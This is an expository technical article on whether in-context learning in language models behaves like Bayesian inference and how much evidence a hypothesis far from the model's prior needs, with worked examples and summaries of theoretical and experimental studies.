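# Limits of in-context learning for hypotheses far from the model's prior

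## In-context learning and Bayes' rule: what the question is

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour in response to the text in its context, while its weights stay the same. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine those probabilities. Training adjusts them until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, and after that developers usually freeze them. The context is all the text the model takes as input when it makes a prediction, including anything it has already written.

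The paper that introduced GPT-3, a model from the company OpenAI, made the phenomenon widely known. Its standard form is the few-shot prompt, which gives a few worked examples of a task and leaves the last one unfinished:

```
Review: I laughed from the first scene to the last, and my
children asked to see it again the next day.
Label: positive

Review: Dull and badly acted.
Label: negative

Review: Worth every penny.
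Label:
```

This text doesn't state the task, but a model that has inferred it from the two finished examples will give "positive" most of the probability for the next token. The Stanford AI Lab, in an overview of the subject, finds it puzzling that the model learns from examples even though developers train it only to predict text. Researchers disagree about whether "learning" is the right word. De Wynter (2026) argues in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that the word is correct in the mathematical sense, although the model does not explicitly encode what it observes and relies on its prior knowledge and any examples in the prompt.

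### Bayes' rule, one example at a time

Prior knowledge and examples are also the two ingredients of Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical account of how evidence should change belief. It starts with hypotheses, which here are candidate rules or processes that could have produced the examples in the context. *Deconstructing Bayesian Inference*, an online introduction to the theory, formally defines a hypothesis as a probability measure on infinite sequences of data, so each hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible run of observations.

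The prompt above fits at least two hypotheses. Under the opinion rule, the label records whether the reviewer liked the film. Under the length rule, long reviews get "positive" and short ones get "negative". The long review in the prompt is also the favorable one, so both rules fit both labeled examples. They differ only on "Worth every penny.", which is positive under the opinion rule and negative under the length rule.

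The prior, P(H), is the probability of a hypothesis H before any examples arrive. The likelihood, P(D | H), is the probability that H gives to the examples D. The posterior, P(H | D), is the probability of H once the examples are in, and Bayes' rule connects the three:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

The term P(D), the overall probability of the examples, is awkward to compute because it sums over every hypothesis under consideration. It disappears when one divides the equation for one hypothesis by the equation for another. For the length rule L and the opinion rule O this leaves the odds form:

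P(L | D) / P(O | D) = [P(L) / P(O)] × [P(D | L) / P(D | O)]

The new odds are the old odds times a likelihood ratio. If the examples are independent of one another once the rule is given, that ratio is a product with one factor per example, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds after n examples = prior log-odds + the sum of the n log-likelihood ratios

The evidence per example is the average amount by which one example favours the true hypothesis over its rival. It is in bits when calculated with base-2 logarithms and in nats when calculated with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

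Suppose the opinion rule has a prior of 99 per cent and the length rule 1 per cent. To allow for careless labelling, suppose also that each rule gives a review its own label nine times in ten and the other label one time in ten. The two finished examples in the prompt then leave the odds unchanged, since both rules give them the same probability. But if a short, enthusiastic review is labelled "negative", the length rule gives that label a probability of 0.9 and the opinion rule gives it 0.1, so the likelihood ratio is 9, or 3.17 bits, in favour of the length rule. The table shows how the odds change as more examples of this kind arrive.

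| Telling examples | Odds, length to opinion | Log-odds (bits) | Posterior of the length rule | Probability of "negative" for "Worth every penny." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | −6.63 | 1% | 11% |
| 1 | 1 : 11 | −3.46 | 8% | 17% |
| 2 | 9 : 11 | −0.29 | 45% | 46% |
| 3 | 81 : 11 | 2.88 | 88% | 80% |
| 4 | 729 : 11 | 6.05 | 99% | 89% |

The last column is the posterior predictive, the average of the two rules' predictions weighted by their posteriors. After two telling examples, it is 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.46. This is the quantity to compare with a language model's output, because an observer of the model's behaviour sees only the output. The log-odds rise by the same amount at every step, but the prediction hardly moves at first and then shifts from near one rule's prediction to near the other's within two examples. An observer who stopped after the first telling example might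 well conclude that the learner had ignored it.

Researchers use "prior" to mean the probability that a language model's behaviour implicitly assigns to a hypothesis before the model is given any examples. The model's hypothesis space is the set of hypotheses for which that probability is above zero. Researchers infer both from what the model does, because nobody writes a list of rules and priors into it.

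### Three ways the Bayesian description could fail

Researchers have proposed that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian inference so often that *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* treats this as the natural hypothesis to test. In Xie and colleagues' version, the examples in the prompt help the model locate a concept it acquired in training. On this view, the prior comes from training and the evidence from the context. The open question is how well this description holds when the rule behind the examples is far from anything training favoured.

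In 2026, an online debate considered whether a model with frozen weights could keep acquiring new knowledge from an ever longer context. One participant asked the sceptics whether they believed that in-context learning didn't approximate Bayesian inference at all, that it did so badly, or that it worked well for hypotheses close to the prior but deteriorated with distance. In the third case, hypotheses farther from the prior would take more evidence to reach, and more and more of them would be missing altogether. The sceptic who had opened the debate took no position on the first two options. He objected that the true hypothesis lay far outside the hypothesis space, however long the context.

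The participant thought that either of the first two possibilities would make learning from context alone unworkable. The third would allow a workaround in which the model learns what it can in context, the result is turned into new training text, training on that text updates the weights, and the process repeats from the new prior.

These possibilities are hard to tell apart because a learner that follows Bayes' rule exactly is also slow to accept an improbable rule. In the table, three telling examples were enough to put the length rule ahead. A model that gave each example half its proper weight would need five, but so would a perfectly Bayesian model that began with odds of 10,000 to 1 against the length rule. We couldn't tell which model it was from the number of examples alone, but we could from the full run of predictions. With discounted evidence (evidence that moves the model less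 than it should under Bayes' rule), the log-odds rise too little at each step, whereas with a low prior they start lower and rise at the proper rate.

The third possibility also combines two problems that need different remedies. An improbable hypothesis is in the hypothesis space but has a very small prior. Its shortfall in log-odds is finite, so enough good examples will make it up. A missing hypothesis has a prior of zero, and no number of examples can raise its odds, because zero times any finite likelihood ratio is still zero.

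### What "far from the prior" can mean

The participant described hypotheses as "further away" in some metric but did not say which one. The phrase has at least four meanings in use, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

The plainest way for a hypothesis to be far from the prior is to have low prior probability. The length rule is easy to state, and a capable model would probably follow it on request, but very little text labels reviews that way. Razeghi and colleagues, whose work the Stanford AI Lab summarises, offer some evidence that frequency in training matters. They gave worked examples of addition, multiplication and unit conversion to GPT-J, which was trained on a known collection of text called the Pile. Its performance correlated strongly with how often the numbers and units in a problem occurred in the Pile. The correlation held even when "#" replaced the word "times",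 so that only the examples revealed the operation. This measures a prior over rules only indirectly, because the familiarity of the numbers varied while the rule, such as multiplication, stayed the same.

In experiments on small models, distance from the prior can be a literal distance in space. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) describes a line of work in which researchers train models on sequences of pairs (x, f(x)), with f drawn from some class of functions, and then test them on unseen functions from the same class. If the functions are linear, f(x) = w · x, each task is a point given by its list of coefficients w, and the distance between any two tasks can be measured. If the experimenter draws each coefficient from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, tasks farther from the centre have lower prior density. The log prior density at w is ½‖w‖² nats lower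 than at the centre, which comes to 12.5 nats, or 18 bits, at distance 5.

Distance and low prior probability need not go together. If the experimenter had drawn w uniformly from a ball of radius 5, a task at distance 4.9 from the centre would be exactly as probable as one at the centre, and a task at 5.1 would have a prior probability of zero. If training had used only a thousand fixed values of w, a learner with exactly that prior would assign zero probability to a task midway between two of them, however close they were.

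A rule can also be far from the model's prior because it conflicts with a strong default. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min and colleagues gave few-shot prompts to 12 models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification datasets and 10 multiple-choice ones. They then replaced the correct answer in each example with one drawn at random from the permitted answers. Performance fell only slightly and stayed well above performance with no examples. It fell much further, by up to 16 percentage points, when the inputs were random sentences from a news corpus, and by a similar amount when the answers were random English words. The Stanford AI Lab takes this to mean that the models may already have learned the mapping in training, and that the kind of input, the set of answers and the format were enough for them to retrieve it. However, random answers don't consistently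 support a competing rule, so the experiment shows that a default survives without support from the labels, but not that it survives labels that systematically contradict it.

A strong default affects a model's early predictions differently from a merely low prior. Suppose the true rule has a prior of one in a thousand. If 999 other rules share the remaining probability equally and make different predictions, the model will be uncertain at first, whereas if a single default rule holds all of it, the model will start out confident in the wrong answer.

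The last meaning is that the true process is absent from the hypothesis space, which is called misspecification. Suppose the person who labelled the reviews marked a review "positive" if its first letter came before N. A learner that had only the opinion rule and the length rule would keep dividing its belief between them and would never learn the alphabetical rule, however many reviews it saw. A language model can be misspecified even though it gives every token, and therefore every possible list of labels, a probability above zero. It may still lack the rule that would make the right labels probable in every new case.

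A model's hypothesis space may include tasks that never appear in its training text. The Stanford AI Lab's overview cites a test by Rong in which GPT-3 learned, almost perfectly, an artificial task where sports were labeled as animals and vegetables as sports. Probably no document in the training data did this. The overview suggests that a model may build such a rule from parts it already has, such as the general operation of permuting labels. If so, the hypothesis was already in the space as a combination of those parts.

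Failure to learn the length rule is also inconclusive. Ten telling examples like those in the table multiply the odds in favor of the length rule by about 3.5 billion. A model that still assigned a higher probability to the opinion rule after all ten might have no length rule in its hypothesis space, or it might have started at ten billion to one against the length rule and need one more example.

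## The case for treating in-context learning as Bayesian inference

Nobody programs Bayes' rule into a language model. The argument that models follow it anyway starts from what training rewards, and it has four premises:

1. Training text is a mixture. Each document comes from some hidden task or topic, which varies from document to document.
2. The predictor with the lowest expected loss on such a mixture is the posterior predictive.
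3. Training produces a network close to that predictor.
4. A few-shot prompt looks enough like something the mixture could produce.

If all four hold, a model's predictions will be close to those of a Bayesian whose prior probability for each task is that task's share of the training text. The evidence is most mixed on whether training gets the network that close to Bayesian predictions.

### Training text as a mixture

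Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, assume that every training document starts with a latent concept θ drawn at random from a prior p(θ). The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, which moves at random through hidden states and emits a token at each one. A reader sees only the tokens. For example, short biographies tend to go from name to nationality to occupation, and the next word is much easier to predict once the reader has recognised this pattern.

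Real documents don't come labelled with concepts, and there are many ways to divide the same text into them. The length rule for film reviews could count as one hypothesis or as fifty, one for each word count at which a review becomes "long". The choice doesn't change the predictions, because the posterior predictive sums over all fifty, but it does affect any statement about how improbable "the" hypothesis was.

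Experiments can also test the role of the mixture. Xie and colleagues generated a small artificial training set called GINC, with about 10 million tokens in 1,000 documents, from five equally likely concepts. They used it to train transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, and LSTMs, an older type that reads a sequence one token at a time into a fixed-size memory. Both learned in context. But when the researchers trained a four-layer transformer on documents from a single concept, extra examples in the prompt no longer helped. In-context learning also failed after training on random text that contained every possible transition between tokens. The networks apparently needed documents that were internally consistent but different from one another.

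### The best predictor on a mixture

Let c be a context, p(y | c) the frequency with which token y follows c in the mixture, and q(y | c) the model's prediction. The log loss is −log q(y | c), and its expected value in context c is

−Σ p(y | c) log q(y | c) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the true frequencies, which the model cannot change. KL(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from p. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so the best possible prediction is p(y | c) itself. Because the text is a mixture, that frequency expands to

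p(y | c) = Σ p(y | c, θ) p(θ | c), summed over θ, where p(θ | c) is proportional to p(θ) × p(c | θ)

This is the posterior predictive, with Bayes' rule supplying the weights.

The film reviews show why no one has to program Bayes' rule into the model. Suppose that 99 per cent of the training documents follow the opinion rule and 1 per cent the length rule, with the same careless labelling as before. Among the documents that open with two telling examples, 45 per cent follow the length rule, and the next short, enthusiastic review is labelled "negative" in 46 per cent. A model that matches this frequency outputs the same figure that Bayes' rule gave in the earlier table.

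This step is a theorem, so objections can only concern what it covers. The loss is an average over the contexts that the mixture produces. If no training task could have produced a context, the model's output there doesn't affect the loss, so the theorem doesn't constrain it. The theorem also covers only training on text prediction, and developers usually train chat assistants further with other objectives. Finally, the theorem applies to every architecture, and Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) point out in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* that it identifies the best function without showing that any particular network can represent or learn it.

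### How close trained networks come

Agarwal and colleagues tested this with "Bayesian wind tunnels", artificial prediction tasks that have too many possible rules for a network to memorise and a Bayesian answer that can be calculated exactly. In one task, each sequence uses a new random one-to-one mapping (a bijection) from 20 symbols to 20 symbols. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, such mappings. The sequence reveals one input-output pair at a time and never repeats an input. The correct prediction spreads probability evenly over the outputs that have not yet appeared, so its entropy falls from 4.3 bits at the start to 1 bit when two outputs remain.

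A transformer with 2.67 million weights matched that entropy to within 0.003 bits on average, over 2,000 bijections not seen in training. Different predictions can have the same entropy, so the researchers also compared the full distributions and found a divergence below 0.01 nats. Another wind tunnel used hidden Markov models with five states. Each sequence began with the model's transition and emission probabilities, and the network had to track the hidden state. Its average entropy error was 0.000075 bits over 20 steps, the length it had trained on, and 0.029 bits over 50. On linear regression with three coefficients, a transformer's divergence from the exact Bayesian prediction was 0.034 nats. The tasks were not trivial, since a plain feedforward network of matching size was off by 1.85 bits on the bijections.

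These results are impressive, but the priors were weak. Every bijection was equally likely, and the regression coefficients came from a standard normal distribution in both training and testing. The experiments didn't specifically test rules that were rare in training.

Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, vary the prior. They put 20 datasets from related regression tasks before the dataset of interest in the context, so that a network could infer which coefficients were typical. In training, the mean of the coefficients lay between −8 and 8. Within that range, a small transformer closely matched a Bayesian calculation that had the same information. When the mean lay outside the range and the target task had few observations, the transformer's predictions were closer than the Bayesian calculation's to those of an ideal reference that knew the true prior.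 This is a slight problem for the theory, because a Bayesian with the training prior would give means outside the range no probability. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the network extrapolates across priors.

The most damaging evidence comes from a follow-up to the wind tunnels, *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026). Half of its training sequences came from arbitrary bijections and half from a structured class, such as the rotations f(x) = x + c mod 16, which shift every number by the same amount and wrap around at 16. If the function is a rotation, the first pair determines the shift, so the second and third outputs are certain. Under an arbitrary bijection, those outputs have probabilities of 1/15 and 1/14. Three pairs that match a rotation therefore favour it by 210 to 1, and with even prior odds its posterior is 99.5 per cent.

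The table gives the average entropy error of a transformer with 2.8 million weights. In one condition each symbol had a fixed meaning, and in the other the researchers reshuffled the meanings for every sequence. For the rotations, each reshuffled sequence began with a key to the new order.

| Structured class | Fixed meanings | Reshuffled meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Involutions (symbols swapped in pairs) | 0.011 bits | 0.009 bits |
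| Rotations, x + c mod 16 | 0.12 bits | 1.28 bits |
| Multiplications, cx mod 17 | 0.03 bits | 1.17 bits |
| Affine rules, ax + b mod 17 | 1.11 bits | also failed |

A network can recognise an involution without arithmetic by checking whether an earlier pair has appeared again in reverse. With reshuffled rotations, it learned to rule out outputs that had already appeared, but not to use the structure of the rotations. Size made little difference, and a network with 316 million weights still had an error of 1.17 bits. A separate network learned to read the key perfectly, but one trained to read the key and add a shift was right only 18.6 per cent of the time, compared with 6.25 per cent for guessing.

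The structured class had a prior of one half in all of these experiments. So a hypothesis can be very common in the training data and still be missing from the network's behaviour, because the network never learned the computation that would detect it. Dalal and colleagues present this as a limit of their training method and leave open whether a better one would succeed. For the affine rules, they did not try the gradual curriculum and longer training they had used for rotations.

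A defender of the Bayesian description could reply, perhaps correctly, that the model is still Bayesian but its hypothesis space is limited to what it can compute. If so, researchers can't infer the model's prior from the frequencies in its training text, and the description becomes hard to refute unless they can measure the prior independently.

### The Bayes gap and what it averages over

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, approach the question of closeness mathematically. Their prompts consist of numerical pairs (x, y), and the mixture contains a finite number of task types, of which linear functions might be one. For squared error, a model's expected error splits exactly in two:

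expected error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The model's expected squared error is the sum of the Bayes gap and the posterior variance. The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's prediction M and the Bayesian prediction B, which is the posterior mean. The posterior variance is the uncertainty about the true value f that remains after the examples. The sum comes from writing f − M as (f − B) + (B − M), squaring it and averaging. The cross term averages to zero because B is the average of f given the context. Better training can reduce the Bayes gap but not the posterior variance, which falls only as the prompt includes more examples.

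The split holds for any bounded predictor, including one that ignores the prompt, so it doesn't by itself justify the paper's title. The main support comes from an upper bound on the gap, which Wakayama and Suzuki prove for a simplified transformer that gives all examples equal weight. The bound shrinks as the number and length of the training prompts increase. In experiments with the more realistic GPT-2 architecture, the measured gap generally shrank as each increased, and about three examples were often enough to identify whether a task was linear.

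They also bound the error that comes from not knowing the task type. One term in this bound is proportional to

[(1 − α) / α] × e^(−Dk/2)

Here α is the share of the true task type in the mixture, k is the number of examples, and D is the minimum evidence per example, in nats, against any wrong type. The fraction is the prior odds against the true type, so the bound is weaker for rarer types.

For a task type outside the mixture, α is zero, so the bound gives no guarantee. Wakayama and Suzuki analyse a change in the distribution of the inputs x between training and use, but they keep the distribution of tasks fixed. Tasks outside the mixture have to be studied experimentally, and both Raventós and colleagues and *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* have tested them.

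A network with a small Bayes gap can also be far from Bayesian on rare tasks inside the mixture, because the gap is an average over training prompts. If the average gap is 0.001 and one task type makes up a thousandth of the prompts, the gap on that type alone could be as large as 1.

### Prompts unlike the training text

A few-shot prompt joins examples in ways that are unlikely in ordinary text. In the biographies that Xie and colleagues use as an illustration, a nationality leads to an occupation, but in a prompt "German" may be followed by "Mahatma Gandhi" as the next example begins. If the join between two examples were equally improbable under every concept, the factor would cancel out of the odds and do no harm. The joins can distort the inference, however, if they happen to be more probable under a wrong concept than under the right one.

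Xie and colleagues prove that the true concept θ* prevails if it meets a condition they call distinguishability. For every rival θ,

Σ KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim, summed over the k tokens of one example

The left-hand side is the average evidence that one example supplies for θ* over θ, summed over its tokens. The right-hand side bounds the misleading evidence from the unnatural start of an example and from the delimiter (such as a line break) that separates it from the next. When the condition holds, the posterior weight of every other θ shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate, and the model's most probable output converges on the correct one.

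Longer examples make the condition easier to satisfy, because the evidence grows with each token while the allowance for misleading evidence from the joins between examples stays the same. If each token provided 0.5 nats of evidence and the allowance were 2 nats, three-token examples would fail the condition and five-token examples would meet it. Input tokens also count as evidence, which may help explain why the models that Min and colleagues tested still did well when the labels in the prompt were random.

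In line with the theory, accuracy in the GINC experiments rose with both the number and the length of the examples. With 64 examples of ten tokens each and a vocabulary of 50, a four-layer transformer chose the correct output 60 per cent of the time, a 16-layer one 85 per cent and an LSTM 96 per cent. In some settings, accuracy was lower with the first few examples than with none, and recovered only as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar format caused the drop.

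Reordering the same four examples also changed accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent. Order doesn't matter to a Bayesian who treats the examples as independent given the task. In a hidden Markov model, though, the hidden state carries over from one example to the next, so exact inference can depend somewhat on order.

The theorem assumes that the language model fits its training distribution exactly and that θ* is one of the concepts in the mixture. When the researchers prompted the four-layer transformer with five random concepts from outside the mixture, in-context learning failed. The theorem also describes the limit of infinitely many examples, where the size of a positive prior makes no difference, so we can't use it to work out how many examples a rare concept would take.

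### Matching Bayes' rule and computing it

People who call in-context learning Bayesian may mean that the model's outputs match Bayes' rule, that the network computes a posterior internally, or that the model explores hypotheses one after another. The argument from training loss supports only the claim about outputs. Even that claim is hard to check on natural text, because nobody can calculate the correct posterior. Researchers instead use indirect methods such as the martingale test, which checks for systematic drift in a model's predictions.

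The wind tunnels show that outputs matching Bayesian inference reveal little about a network's internal computation. On the bijection task, Agarwal and colleagues measured an average error of 0.007 bits for a transformer, 0.009 for an LSTM and 0.010 for Mamba, a newer design. Neither the LSTM nor Mamba uses attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. Any of these networks can do the task by keeping a list of the outputs that have appeared and spreading the probability over the rest, without representing 2.4 × 10^18 mappings. In *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, Wu (2026) makes the related point that, in causal learning, correct posterior prediction does not establish how a learner acquired its hypotheses.

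Agarwal and colleagues tested the bijection transformer's internal computation directly by disabling its layers one at a time, and the entropy error rose more than tenfold in every case. By the end of training, the outputs of its attention mechanism lay along a smooth curve, ordered by how uncertain the correct prediction was. The network thus seems to represent its uncertainty. These results do not show that it multiplies priors by likelihoods, and they come from small networks trained on a single kind of task.

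### Gradient descent as a rival reading

A rival account is that the transformer runs a learning algorithm on the examples in its context. Developers train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error. According to Dalal and colleagues, von Oswald and colleagues showed that a layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the usual attention mechanism, can carry out one such step on a least-squares problem. The step updates an implicit set of regression coefficients, which exists only while the network processes the prompt, and leaves the network's own weights unchanged.

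The Bayesian reading concerns which function the network computes, and the gradient-descent reading concerns how it computes it, so they can both be true. Take linear regression in which each coefficient has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. The posterior mean is the w that minimises

Σ (y − w · x)² + ‖w‖²

Gradient descent on this expression, with small enough steps, converges to the posterior mean. A network could therefore do Bayesian inference by gradient descent.

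The two readings can give different predictions when the network takes only one gradient step of fixed size. With a single coefficient, the posterior mean is Σxy / (Σx² + 1), while one step of size η from w = 0 gives η Σxy. Suppose every training prompt has four examples with inputs of 1 or −1. A step size of 1/5 then reproduces the posterior mean exactly, and if the true coefficient is 2 and the examples happen to contain no noise, both methods give 1.6. If the inputs are 2 and −2 instead, the posterior mean is 32/17, or about 1.9, but the single step gives 6.4, so the network would be far off on this unfamiliar prompt even though the true coefficient is still 2.

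### Averaging over hypotheses and exploring them

A posterior predictive averages over all hypotheses at once, rather than trying one rule, rejecting it and moving on to another. "Exploration" is therefore a poor description of a single forward pass, which is one run through the network's layers to produce next-token probabilities. The term better describes written reasoning, where a model can state a candidate rule, check it against the examples and discard it, and every later token depends on what the model has already written.

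Exploration of this kind can still produce Bayesian outputs. Suppose that, after two informative film reviews, a model wrote down either the opinion rule or the length rule at random, with probabilities equal to their posteriors, and then used that rule to label the next short, enthusiastic review. It would choose the length rule in 45 per cent of runs and answer "negative" in 46 per cent, the same rate as if it had averaged the two rules' predictions. An observer could distinguish the two methods only by reading the intermediate text.

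However, written reasoning doesn't guarantee good inference. Dalal and colleagues gave the involution task in plain text to several language models that newer ones have since replaced. GPT-4o was the best of them at telling involutions from arbitrary bijections. Its next-token probabilities moved in the right direction as evidence accumulated, but its entropy error was 0.60 bits, compared with 0.011 for the small transformer trained on the task. Part of that gap may reflect a different prior, since the prompt described the function as a bijection and did not mention that half the functions were involutions.

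When the researchers asked GPT-4o to think step by step, its accuracy was 9 per cent, compared with 21.4 per cent for its direct next-token predictions and 6.25 per cent for guessing. It correctly wrote that the answer had to be an unused number, but it did not identify the involution pattern and guessed among the remaining numbers. The comparison used one prompt template and small samples, so it is weak evidence about reasoning in general.

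## How much evidence an improbable hypothesis needs

For a learner that follows Bayes' rule, a low prior has a definite cost in examples. The log-odds of the true rule reach zero, where it is as probable as its rival, once the evidence has made up the initial shortfall:

examples needed ≈ log(prior odds against the true rule) / evidence per example

Suppose the true rule has a prior of one in a million. The odds against it are 999,999 to 1, which is 19.9 bits. The evidence per example depends on how sharply the two rules disagree. Say there are two possible labels, and the true rule gives one of them probability p while the rival gives it 1 − p. An example generated by the true rule then adds log₂(p / (1 − p)) bits with probability p, and subtracts the same amount with probability 1 − p. The average is

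(2p − 1) × log₂(p / (1 − p))

With p = 0.95 this comes to 3.82 bits per example, so the learner needs about 6 examples to reach 19.9 bits (19.9 / 3.82 ≈ 5.2). With p = 0.6 it comes to only 0.117 bits per example, and the learner needs about 171 examples.

| Prior of the true rule | Shortfall | Examples at 0.95 against 0.05 | Examples at 0.6 against 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 3 | 86 |
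| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits | 6 | 171 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 29.9 bits | 8 | 256 |

If each example strongly favors the rule, making the rule a thousand times less likely under the prior adds two or three to the number of examples needed. Using examples that only weakly favor the rule multiplies the number needed by about 33, whatever the prior.

A small prior therefore takes few examples to overcome when the examples are diagnostic. A rule that appeared in one of ten trillion training documents would start 43 bits behind, and 12 sharp examples would make that up. If a model needed 200 sharp examples, the prior alone could explain this only if it were about one in 10^230, so a need for hundreds of diagnostic examples calls for some other explanation.

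The model might discount the evidence, or its hypothesis space might not include the rule. The examples might also be diagnostic for the experimenter but not for the model, since the formula uses the probabilities the model itself would assign under each rule. A model that had the length rule for film reviews but often misjudged length might give the right label a probability of only 0.6. The reshuffled rotations that Dalal and colleagues tested are an extreme case, because the network never learned the computation that would have made the examples informative.

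### What the simple estimate leaves out

The estimate gives the point where the average log-odds reach zero, and individual prompts vary around it. At 0.6 against 0.4, each example raises or lowers the log-odds by 0.585 bits, so the true rule needs about 34 more favourable examples than unfavourable ones. The average prompt reaches that margin after 171 examples, but roughly half of all prompts of that length do not, and it takes about 350 examples for 97.5 per cent of prompts to reach it. Chance matters less with sharp examples, since five correctly labelled ones are enough for a one-in-a-million rule, and seven are enough if one of them is mislabelled.

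Many examples don't distinguish the rules. If the opinion rule and the length rule disagree on only one review in ten, the average evidence falls to 0.38 bits per review, and the number of examples needed rises from 6 to 53.

The formula also treats all the alternatives to the true rule as one rival. Suppose instead that a million error-free rules are equally probable, and that each label eliminates half of the remaining wrong ones. Each example then provides about 1 bit of evidence for the true rule over all the others combined, so the learner needs about 20 examples. It needed only 6 against a single rival that gave each correct label a probability of 0.05. Correct labels are stronger evidence against a confident wrong default because the default gives them a low probability. A low prior for the true rule is therefore a poor explanation for a model keeping to its default through dozens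 of clear counterexamples.

### A proof that a finite number is enough

Xie and colleagues' theorem covers only the limit of infinitely many examples. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved what they describe as the first results for a finite number. They ask how many examples bring a model's error within a chosen tolerance of the best possible error, with a chosen level of confidence. Their answer grows polynomially in

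log(1 / (c₁c₂c₃)) and 1 / Δ

as well as in the length of an example and the logarithm of the permitted failure rate. Δ is the smallest evidence per example against any rival, and c₃ is a lower bound on the prior of every task. The constant c₁ measures how nearly independent the text on either side of a line break is, with 1 meaning fully independent, and c₂ is the lowest probability that any task ever gives to any token.

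In the theorem, as in the simple estimate, the number of examples depends on the logarithm of the prior. This dependence is polynomial, so the number could grow with the logarithm's square or cube rather than in proportion to it. The assumption about c₃ is also essential because, as Wies and colleagues point out, a task with an arbitrarily low prior would be nearly impossible to recognise.

The proof requires Δ to exceed 8 log(1 / (c₁c₂)). In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, c₂ can't be higher than 1/50,000, so each example must provide at least 87 nats (125 bits) of evidence, about six times the shortfall of a one-in-a-million task. A single token can provide at most log(1 / c₂), so the guarantee never applies when all the evidence is in a one-token label. It can apply when long inputs identify the task, and then it holds even if the labels in the prompt are random. The theorem supports the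 logarithmic form, but only for examples so informative that a low prior would hardly matter.

### How fast the prior thins out

With tasks such as linear functions, which form a continuum, the cost of distance depends on how quickly the training distribution thins out. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, prove a bound for a Bayesian predictor that sees a context of T data points from a true task θ*:

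expected error ≤ [(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)] × log(1 / π(θ*)) / T + a remainder of order (log T) / T

Here π(θ*) is the density of the training distribution at the true task, and it must be above zero. The "error" is a Rényi divergence, which measures how much the data distribution of a task drawn from the posterior differs from that of the true task, averaged over the length of the context. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, specifies which Rényi divergence is used. If log(1 / π(θ*)) doubles, the context must be twice as long to keep the first term the same. The remainder doesn't depend appreciably on the prior, and because it shrinks a little more slowly than the first term, the influence of the prior fades in very long contexts.

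Take a task with one coefficient, θ = 10. Under a standard Gaussian prior (the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1), log(1 / π) is

½ × 10² + ½ log(2π) = 50.9 nats

A Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom also peaks at zero, but its density falls as a power of the distance, so it has much heavier tails. Its density at 10 is about 0.00031, which gives 8.1 nats. Rescaling the distribution to variance 1, to match the Gaussian, raises this only to 9.7 nats. The first term of the bound is therefore five or six times larger under the Gaussian.

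The two priors also produce different estimates. Suppose a learner sees four examples with inputs of 1 or −1 and assumes a noise variance of 1, but the outputs happen to contain no noise. With the Gaussian prior, it estimates the coefficient as 8. With the unscaled t prior, the most probable value is 9.9. A Gaussian prior pulls estimates towards zero in proportion to their distance from it, whereas the pull of a t prior weakens far from the centre.

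Azizian and Hasan tested the theory by training small transformers on linear regression with eight coefficients and 64 examples per context. They drew the training coefficients from t distributions with 3, 5 or 10 degrees of freedom, or from a Gaussian, all with the same variance. They drew the test coefficients from a Gaussian and moved its mean steadily away from zero. With an unlimited supply of training tasks, the Gaussian-trained network did best at small shifts, and the networks trained on heavier-tailed distributions did best at large ones. On a second problem, predicting the next value of a randomly fluctuating process that drifts back to its mean, heavy tails again helped at large shifts and only slightly worsened performance on familiar tasks.

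The results of varying the width of the Gaussian fit the theory less well. Only the error on familiar tasks changed, and wider distributions made it worse. By the formula, widening should help on distant tasks. For example, raising the variance from 1 to 4 would cut log(1 / π) at θ = 10 from 51 nats to 14.

Longer contexts also helped less as the shift grew. Azizian and Hasan consider this consistent with their theorem, but in exact Bayesian regression longer contexts help more as the shift grows, because a distant task has more error to remove. In the one-coefficient problem with unit noise, going from four examples to eight lowers the expected squared error by 2.8 if the true coefficient is 10, and by only 0.09 if it is 1.

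The networks may have stopped behaving like Bayesian predictors on tasks outside their training. A standard Gaussian produces a coefficient above 10 or below −10 about once in 10^23 draws, so a network trained on one will never see such a task. The unscaled t distribution produces one about every 470 draws. Heavy tails may have helped because the networks had trained on distant tasks, but a Bayesian predictor would also do better on those tasks with a heavy-tailed prior, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Azizian and Hasan acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, since they measured prediction error and not the posterior.

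Heavy tails also make it harder for a network trained on a finite set of tasks to generalise to new ones, because a few extreme tasks can dominate what it learns. In a second theorem, Azizian and Hasan bound the gap between a network's error on its training tasks and its expected error on new ones. When the guarantee must hold with very high confidence, the bound includes the factor (1/δ)^(1/q), where δ is the permitted failure rate and q is the order of the highest moment of the prior that the theorem can use. For δ = 0.001, that factor is 32 with 3 degrees of freedom (q = 2) and about 2 with 10 degrees of freedom (q = 9). Other terms also depend on q, so these figures only indicate the direction of the effect.

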